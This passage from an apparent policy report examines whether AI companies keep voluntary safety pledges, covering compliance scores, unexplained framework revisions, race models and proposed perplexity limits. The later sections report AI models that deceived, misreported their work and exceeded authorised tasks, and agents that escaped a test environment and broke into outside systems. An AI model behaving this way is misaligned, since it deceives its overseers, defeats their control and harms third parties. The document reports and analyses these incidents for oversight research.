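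The study would have to be much larger than the one in 2018. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60%, it would need about 390 developers in each condition if they acted independently. But members of a team tend to behave alike, so each adds less information. With teams of five and a modest correlation of 0.1 between teammates, it would need about 550 developers, or 110 teams, in each condition. A study with four conditions would need about 2,200 developers, or fewer if several problems were planted for each person.

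No university could run this study without the companies, and a company might not welcome proof that its staff ignore its code. The researchers would therefore need a written agreement, made before the first team is assigned, that they can publish the result.

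## Do companies do what they pledged?

A company decides for itself whether to keep a public promise, while a manager can overrule a developer who follows a code of ethics. Outsiders have checked several of these company promises and found that the largest developers do much of what they pledged. These developers have shown the least evidence of protecting their models from theft and letting outsiders report flaws. It is much harder to establish whether the pledges caused any of this. Companies have also been rewriting some of the promises, often without saying exactly what they changed.

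### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts red-team its models. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

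Two authors separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. That rate is decent but not impressive, since about half the final answers were yes and two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the promises.

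The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest (13.3%), though it had signed about a year after most of the others. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises them. None had a programme that fulfilled the promise to help citizens understand AI.

The table covers the three promises that matter most for cooperation on security. The counts come from the company-by-company scores.

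| What a company had to show | Companies, of 16 | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| It shares non-public safety information with other companies | 8 | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Its forum shares information on risks | 7 | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| It shares non-public safety information with government | 2 | An agreement with the US AI Safety Institute |
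| Its existing bug bounty covers AI systems | 7 | The bounty's published rules |
| It set up a bounty, contest or prize | 4 | An announcement of the programme |
| It has security practices for model weights | 4 | A description of its security controls |
| It limits access to the weights to staff who need it | 3 | A description of its access controls |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Anthropic's safety framework |

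Companies averaged 34.4% on outside reporting, and half of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues found this surprising because a bug bounty works only if people know about it, so a company that runs one has a strong reason to publicize it.

The information-sharing results depend heavily on membership. Every company got a point for belonging to the government's consortium, whether or not it shared any information there. Forum members also got points for sharing information on risks, although they didn't sign their agreement to do so until March 2025, three months after the cutoff for evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that shared information with government, had given the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models, which is much stronger evidence of sharing than membership is.

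Wang and colleagues give two averages for weight security, 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The 16 companies could earn 48 points across three indicators, and five of them earned eight points in total, or 17%. The higher figure adds three points that Palantir received automatically because, as far as the researchers knew, it does not develop frontier models. The lower figure is better because it credits only companies that showed some evidence. Palantir's three points, and one point for information sharing that appears in the paper's text but not in its tables, also explain why the individual scores average 52.5% rather than 53.3%.

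Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking, but eight of the 16 got all four points automatically because their main models did not produce images or sound. Those four points equal Apple's entire score. The companies whose main models do produce images or sound still averaged 83.9%, so watermarking remains the promise with the most evidence that companies kept it.

### What the scores can't show

A company that did the work but published nothing about it scored zero, even though only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to tell the public anything. A company might also keep an excellent programme for catching disloyal employees quiet to avoid helping those employees evade it. The 17% score for weight security is therefore good evidence that companies disclose little, but weaker evidence that their weights are poorly protected. The need for secrecy doesn't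 justify all of the missing disclosure, because at least one company publicly met each security indicator without obviously endangering itself.

The scoring was generous in other ways. Wang and colleagues accepted companies' own descriptions of their practices and gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides child abuse from investigators.

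A more serious limit is that nobody scored the companies before they signed, and some of the points are for things they were already doing. OpenAI earned credit for a bug bounty it launched in April 2023, three months before the pledge. Two of Meta's points rest on a climate partnership and a teaching programme it announced in 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a source from 2019.

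The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to tell whether joining the Frontier Model Forum makes companies keep their promises. In the paper, the Forum's six members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership itself earned two of the 30 points, but leaving out those two indicators narrows the difference by only three or four percentage points, so most of it must come from something other than those points.

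The most likely explanation is that the Forum's members were already different. They are the largest developers of frontier models, and the White House wrote the pledge with such developers in mind. They can pay for red teams and long technical reports, and they face more questions from journalists. A company like that would probably have scored well without the Forum, and perhaps without the pledge. Inflection, which signed in July 2023 alongside the six but was not a member, scored 36.7%. Membership may matter, or small companies may do less, but we can't tell which from a single company.

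### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. The table shows their status in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
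| Published something narrower (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its own devices) |
| Published nothing of the kind (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The number of developers with a public framework had apparently not risen by September 2026. Zhu (2026) tried to collect every public framework for *Silent Revision* and still counted twelve developers. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the problem isn't specific to China. The French company Mistral had not published one either.

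Still, the timing suggests that this pledge had some effect. More than half of the twelve frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). xAI's first draft is dated 10 February, the day of the deadline and the opening of the summit, which is probably not a coincidence. The pledge doesn't explain all twelve frameworks, since Anthropic had already published its own in September 2023, but it probably led several other companies to write one sooner and a few to write one at all.

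### Grading the frameworks and the companies

Publishing a framework achieves little if it doesn't commit the company to much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

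In the first version of the study, scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. The standard is demanding for a young field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, since nuclear engineers have had decades to work out how to measure danger. The scores also rate companies' documents, so a careful company could score low because it wrote a poor one.

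Stelling and colleagues concluded that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will decide or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. This finding matters more than the grades. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards for a model that could help with a biological weapon, the company can release the model with almost any safeguard and claim to have complied. Researchers then can't measure compliance, however much access they have.

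Two other projects grade companies rather than frameworks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which Wang and colleagues based their own method, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in May 2024. The organisers revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI between the two editions, so the averages aren't strictly comparable.

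IBM ranked first in that edition with 95, but it had scored only 53.3% on the White House promises and has not published a full safety framework. A company can be very open about its models without having done what it promised.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts reads public documents and companies' survey responses, then gives each company a letter grade. The December 2025 edition assessed eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D-. The grades reflect whether the experts think a company does enough. They are less useful for judging whether it kept its promises, since a company could fully keep a modest promise and still deserve a D.

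### How companies rewrite their promises

All of these assessments consider a promise as it stood on a certain date, but companies can change their promises. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain such changes publicly, and Zhu set out to measure how much of each change a reader could learn from the company's explanation.

Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve frameworks, along with their changelogs, marked-up copies and blog posts. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments from the old text to the new across twelve of their revisions. A change counted as material if it altered what the company had to do, for example by narrowing the range of models to test or turning "will" into "may". Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

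Companies had explained eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes:

- **140 (36%)** were clear from the explanation.
- **134 (34%)** fell under something the explanation mentioned only in general terms, as when a company reports that it has made its procedures more flexible.
- **118 (30%)** did not appear in the explanation at all.

On a strict reading, Zhu counts both the second and third groups as "silent", which gives the headline figure of 64%. On a lenient reading, only the third group is silent.

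xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them. The latest, made between December 2025 and June 2026, contained 44 material changes, more than half of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, so these unexplained revisions look like a plain failure to keep one of them.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them into another document. Companies were less open about these changes than about changes that made the company look more careful. The table covers the eight explained revisions and uses the strict reading.

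| Kind of change | Number | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 130 (70%) |
| Commitment added | 151 | 94 (62%) |
| Commitment strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) |

Google DeepMind's framework had set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, described as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates", without the number or the dates. When DeepMind announced that version, it said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had promised in its earlier framework to keep enabling research by outsiders and access for governments. The second version kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change.

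The exact percentages warrant caution. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and Claude models, whose maker wrote some of the frameworks, did much of the first pass and all of the checking. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an explanation had fully disclosed a change or only hinted at it. Their coding put the strict rate for that sample at 52% or 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments also lowers the rate from 64% to 49%.

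None of this reverses the direction of the results, but counting changes also treats a minor edit and a major retreat as equal. A weaker commitment also isn't always worse. For example, a company may drop a test because researchers found that it doesn't work. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, as the people who write changelogs may just be prouder of what they added.

Companies can explain their revisions better. Anthropic has published marked-up copies that show every changed word for most of its recent revisions, but not for its largest one.

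### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the earliest of the frameworks and the model for many others. Its best-known promise was that Anthropic would pause unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, dropped that promise.

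Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to *Time* that month, arguing that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors carried on. Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It would still delay a model if it judged both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals.

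Zhu found 86 material changes between version 2.2 and version 3.0. Fifty-six weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic explained at length why it had made the main change, which was to loosen its promises to act alone, but it did not mention 27 of the 86 changes. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Another moved its promises about security audits into a separate compliance document.

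Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told *Time* that he understood the decision but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The conditions for a delay are also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic itself decides whether it is in the lead and how large a risk must be to count as significant. Several companies can also each believe that another is ahead.

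The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and the other signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. Anthropic could reply that each signatory sets its own thresholds and may consider competitors when setting them. The wording allows this, but any company could then escape the promise by changing its thresholds.

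Critics of voluntary guidelines can fairly cite version 3.0, in which Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise and faced no formal penalty. But Anthropic rewrote the promise publicly and took the criticism, when it could have left the old wording in place and ignored it. This suggests that it expected the old wording to constrain it, which is a small piece of evidence that voluntary guidelines can affect what companies do.

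### Evidence that would isolate the effect of a pledge

To measure a pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what companies did before signing and what similar companies did without signing. They could recover some of this from archived web pages by applying the 30 White House indicators to the public record as it stood in June 2023 and at the end of 2024, for both signers and developers that never signed.

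Suppose the signatories' average rose from 38% to 53% over that period, while the average for comparable non-signatories rose from 25% to 36%. (Only the 53% is a real figure.) Of the signatories' 15-point gain, 11 points might have come anyway, as customers and journalists asked more questions, which would leave an effect of about four points. The staggered signing dates would also help test whether the pledge works. Eight companies signed two months after the first seven, and Apple signed a year later, so if the pledge works, each group should improve after its own signing date.

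A study comparing signatories with non-signatories could easily miss a small effect. If companies' improvements typically varied by about 10 points, a comparison of 16 companies in each group would reliably detect only an effect of 10 points or more. There may not be 16 suitable non-signatories, since most large Western developers signed.

Archived pages also don't show work that companies kept private. An auditor bound by confidentiality could check a random sample of the indicators on which companies scored zero. If the auditor found that half of the companies with no published insider-threat programme had one, researchers could correct the scores without exposing any company's defences. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory publish a report after six months on what it did for each promise, partly to clarify what it would have done anyway.

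The most persuasive evidence would come from decisions in which a company gave something up to follow its safety framework. Before each safety review, a product team could record its planned release date and safeguards. An outside auditor would compare that record with what happened and read the minutes to learn why anything changed. If a team had planned to release a model on 1 March but waited until 22 March to finish a test the framework required, the framework caused a three-week delay. If 20 reviews in a row changed nothing, the company might have planned for the framework's requirements in advance, or the framework might require nothing that the company wasn't already doing. The auditor could tell which by checking whether the plans already included steps that the team had taken only because the framework required them.

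## Why competition strains a safety promise

If a safety framework holds a model back for three weeks, the company's rivals have three weeks to win its customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described this collective action problem without numbers. A few invented numbers show how much a disaster must cost a company before self-interest alone makes it careful.

### Two companies and one prize

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100, and each can either be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The risk of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 12% if one rushes and 20% if both rush. A disaster destroys the market and also costs each company D.

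A company that rushes while its rival is careful has an 88% chance of getting 80 and a 12% chance of losing D, so its expected payoff is 0.88 × 80 − 0.12D, or 70.4 − 0.12D. The table gives one company's payoff in each case.

| What the companies do | Expected payoff | D = 100 | D = 300 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 47.5 − 0.05D | 42.5 | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| It rushes, its rival is careful | 70.4 − 0.12D | 58.4 | 34.4 | 22.4 |
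| It is careful, its rival rushes | 17.6 − 0.12D | 5.6 | −18.4 | −30.4 |
| Both rush | 40 − 0.2D | 20 | −20 | −40 |

At D = 100, a company gets a higher payoff by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 58.4 instead of 42.5 if the rival is careful, and 20 instead of 5.6 if the rival rushes. Both therefore rush and get 20 each, although each would get 42.5 if both were careful. Promising each other to be careful doesn't change these payoffs, so each company still has a reason to break the promise.

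If its rival rushes, a company does better by being careful once D exceeds 280 (22.4 ÷ 0.08). If its rival is careful, being careful is better only once D exceeds about 327 (22.9 ÷ 0.07), so above that figure care is best whatever the rival does. Between the two figures, a company does best by doing the opposite of its rival. Each then has a reason to seem reckless, because a company that convinces its rival it will rush regardless leads the rival to be careful.

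In this example, a disaster must cost each company more than three times the value of the whole market before self-interest is enough. Few companies could lose that much, because a bankrupt company stops paying and the remaining harm falls on other people.

The example leaves out harm to the public, and it assumes that the companies are identical, know the risks exactly and choose only once. The last assumption matters most because, if they faced the same choice every year, a company that rushed once would gain 15.9 and then lose 22.5 in each later year in which both rushed. Two patient companies might therefore keep their promise, but only if each could tell whether the other had rushed. The example also divides the losses from a disaster equally, although the company that causes an accident often suffers most from it.

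### When rivals know how close they are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. When μ is large, winning depends more on capability than on reducing safety.

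The model also includes "enmity", e, which measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en). With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

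Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows only its own capability, or if it knows every team's. The table shows the results of their formulas for three cases.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
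| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When skill matters a lot, these risks cause few disasters, because a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which can happen even when both are strong. Learning about rivals therefore raises the risk when enmity is high or skill matters a lot. When enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the second row, it can reduce the risk.

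This finding is about knowing how strong rivals are, so it gives companies no reason to hide vulnerabilities or defences from each other. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement. The safest case, in which teams don't know their own strength or their rivals', is also no longer available, because AI companies constantly test their own models and compare them with those of rivals.

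### A race over speed

Armstrong and colleagues let teams trade safety for speed. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead fixes safety effort and asks how fast companies would choose to go. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that:

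- three companies each choose, once, what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, with 5% going to safety research and the rest to customers;
- a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain;
- half of the industry's eventual value is a prize for one winner, and a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5;
- safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company knows more when it reaches each dangerous level;
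- at full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrations. He also sets the strength of the competition so that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows what would follow if real companies raced this hard, but not whether they do.

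Gan then asks how much a month's delay must improve safety before a company accepts it. He measures safety by cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger in each month. If one rule binds all three companies, a month's delay is worthwhile when it cuts that total by 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for getting paid later. A racing company requires a cut of about 8.3 points: 0.25 for getting paid later, 0.5 because the company counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 because delay gives its rivals better odds of winning the prize.

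| What the companies do | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 75% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |
| One rule binds all three, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| One company slows to 0.06% alone | 35% at each rival | 57% |
| All race, with 25% of computing power on safety | 75% | 54% |

In this model, companies would not keep a voluntary pledge to go at the slow pace. At that pace, another month's delay cuts the hazard by only 0.25 points, far below the 8.3 points that each company requires, so each would speed up again. If only one company kept the pledge, it would achieve 27% of the risk reduction that a binding rule would bring.

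Audits can help in the model if they get companies to do more safety research. Raising safety research's share from 5% to 25% cuts the risk by 21 points, but the companies also respond by racing faster, up to the limit of their remaining computing power. They also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if speed stayed the same, but with the faster race it falls only to 66%. Gan therefore objects that the White House Accord requires audits but sets no limit on speed. He doesn't model how well auditors catch problems, so the benefit of a good audit could be larger.

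The binding rule is almost a 69-month halt. It looks attractive partly because the model doesn't count what companies earn from customers in the meantime. The rule still cuts the risk from 25% to 3.8% when Gan assumes a much lower starting danger. A bigger weakness is that each company in the model chooses its speed only once, so none can punish a rival for breaking the pledge. The threat of punishment might have led the two companies in the first example to keep theirs.

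Gan also finds that companies would slow down if they published all their capability findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. This is compatible with the result from Armstrong and colleagues, who consider a different kind of openness. In their case, a leader hurries because it knows that a rival is close behind.

### What the companies have done

People inside the companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. They are asking for the means to slow down later, not for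 a slowdown now, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement came out days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

The statement is good evidence of how the pressure feels to people who work under it, but weaker evidence that they have no choice. Some signatories help set the pace, and competition is a convenient excuse for an executive who doesn't want to slow down.

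Two months later, on 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model gave up less easily on hard tasks than its predecessor, but was also more deceptive and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

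Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI less than the headlines suggested. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI gave up one upgrade but kept selling GPT-6 Astra, and by November it had GPT-6.2.

Pausing training is a bigger sacrifice because it also delays later models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes a narrower pause, to training on tasks that involve external tools. The pause was OpenAI's second and followed another escape by its agents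 from a secure test environment, according to a headline listed in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but in November it still postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm the new one. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

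### Liability, customers or reputation

Companies may hold back for selfish reasons that the two race models leave out. In the two-company example with D = 100, a company gains at most 15.9 by rushing. If rushing also carried a one-in-five chance of a scandal in which only that company lost 80, the expected loss of 16 would outweigh the gain. Customers could also discourage rushing. If enough of them avoided the hasty company to cut its share of the market from 80 to 61, being careful would be the better choice whatever its rival did.

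Concern for customers probably best explains why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product, especially for a business that gives it access to internal files. Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. But not all customers want caution. Fortune reports that in September, four subscribers sued OpenAI and three other developers, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

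Concern about customers is a weaker explanation for the training pauses, because customers rarely see what happens in training. Liability and reputation are more plausible reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so identifiable victims might sue and officials might investigate. Fear of lawsuits doesn't appear in any of the published explanations, but a company would be unlikely to admit to it. OpenAI's reputation was also at risk, because Altman had backed calls for slower development earlier in September and another breach would have made that look insincere.

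Employees may matter as well. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and suggests that candidates may exaggerate to please their new employer. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose about 7% that day, but index funds also had to buy the stock, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

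One incident can bring lawsuits, lost customers and bad press, so a company's motives are hard to separate. A clearer test would be a case where a company gave up something valuable because of a danger nobody outside had noticed. Anthropic may have done this when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei says the company probably lost much of its several-month lead, but he is the main source for that.

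OpenAI's restraint also followed incidents that outsiders could trace to OpenAI. The race models describe a disaster that ruins every company, including the careful ones. A company may work hard to avoid harm that can be traced to it and still take too much risk of a disaster that ruins the whole industry.

### Agreeing on something to measure

Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In the two-company example, repeated dealings can sustain a promise only if each company can see what the other does. A promise to be "careful" is too vague to check, so the companies would need a limit they could measure.

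In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower values being better. A model that always gave the correct next piece a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which in this example is 0.69 using natural logarithms. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text.

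OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These models gave the correct next piece of text a geometric average probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

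Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning. Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea eight days later. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

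Perplexity captures improvements in method, which a limit on computing power would miss. But it also misses a lot, as Pachocki acknowledges. It doesn't count gains from later training or from letting a model reason step by step. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the disclosure and offers to collaborate, but argues that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. He compares perplexity with an index that combines many tests of finished models. The figures for four OpenAI models come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his reply.

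| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. o3's advantage comes mainly from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

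He also expects companies to game the measure. A company close to the limit could train on less text of the kind in the test, so that its score understated its model's real ability. Outsiders could not tell at present, because OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Anthropic also uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

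An outside evaluator could solve the comparison problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text. That would still miss reinforcement learning, so Kaplan would rather combine several measures. He suggests testing finished models, testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants auditors based inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. The combination would be harder to game than one number, but companies could also more easily dispute whether one of them had exceeded the limit.

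Publishing these figures without an agreement also carries a risk. Pachocki accepts that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, such information can make a race more dangerous. Companies could reduce this risk by giving their exact scores to an evaluator, who would tell the others only whether each company had stayed within the limit.

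## Will rival companies share what they know about attacks and dangers?

A company that reveals how capable its models are may lead a rival to speed up. Warnings about attacks are less sensitive. An attacker who breaks into one developer will probably try the others, so all of them would be safer if they exchanged warnings. But economists who study computer security have found reasons for companies to keep quiet. The record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI companies are most willing to share what they know about outside attackers and least willing to share what they know about their own accidents.

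### Why a free warning may go unsent

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of what they learn to share. A company's spending lowers its own risk of a breach, and what it shares lowers the other company's risk too. The model leaves out the most obvious obstacles to sharing by assuming that sending a warning costs nothing and that neither company gains when the other is hacked.

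In one of the paper's examples, a company that spends x on security and receives the benefit of y from the other company has a 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)) chance of a breach. Suppose a breach costs 100. The table shows the results when each company chooses the spending that is best for itself. Total cost is spending plus the expected loss from a breach.

| What the companies do | A's spending | A's risk of a breach | A's total cost | B's total cost |
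|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 9 | 10% | 19 | 19 |
| Both share everything | 3.6 | 4.6% | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Only B shares | 2.2 | 3.2% | 5.3 | 19 |

Both companies gain a lot if both share, but A does even better by sharing nothing while B shares. If A shares nothing, B has to keep spending 9, and A benefits from all of it. If A shares, B cuts its spending to 3.6 and has less to pass on. Gordon and colleagues conclude that companies free to choose how much to share will share nothing.

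Forcing companies to share would solve only part of the problem. In the example, both companies would be best off if each spent 4.8, but each spends 3.6 because it ignores the benefit to the other. With a different formula, sharing makes a breach slightly more likely (0.194% instead of 0.185%) because the companies save money by relaxing their own defences, so more sharing does not necessarily improve security.

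Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member of a sharing scheme for the losses that other members suffer, minus the losses those members would expect if everyone shared fully. A company that withheld information would then pay for the losses this caused its partners. Someone would have to verify the losses, which would be hard in AI because a jailbroken model may harm people with no connection to any of the companies.

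### When helping a rival pays

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing companies that sell similar products. The companies first choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing is risky because news of a company's breaches may leak and drive customers away.

Sharing can also raise a company's profits indirectly. When company B shares what it knows with its rival A, customers trust A's security more. A can then raise its price, which lets B raise its own. Gal-Or and Ghose find that companies share more when they are larger and when customers can easily switch between their products, because a price war would then hurt them most. Companies never share everything, because at some point the risk of a leak outweighs the gain. They share nothing if sharing doesn't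 make customers more confident in the company that receives the information.

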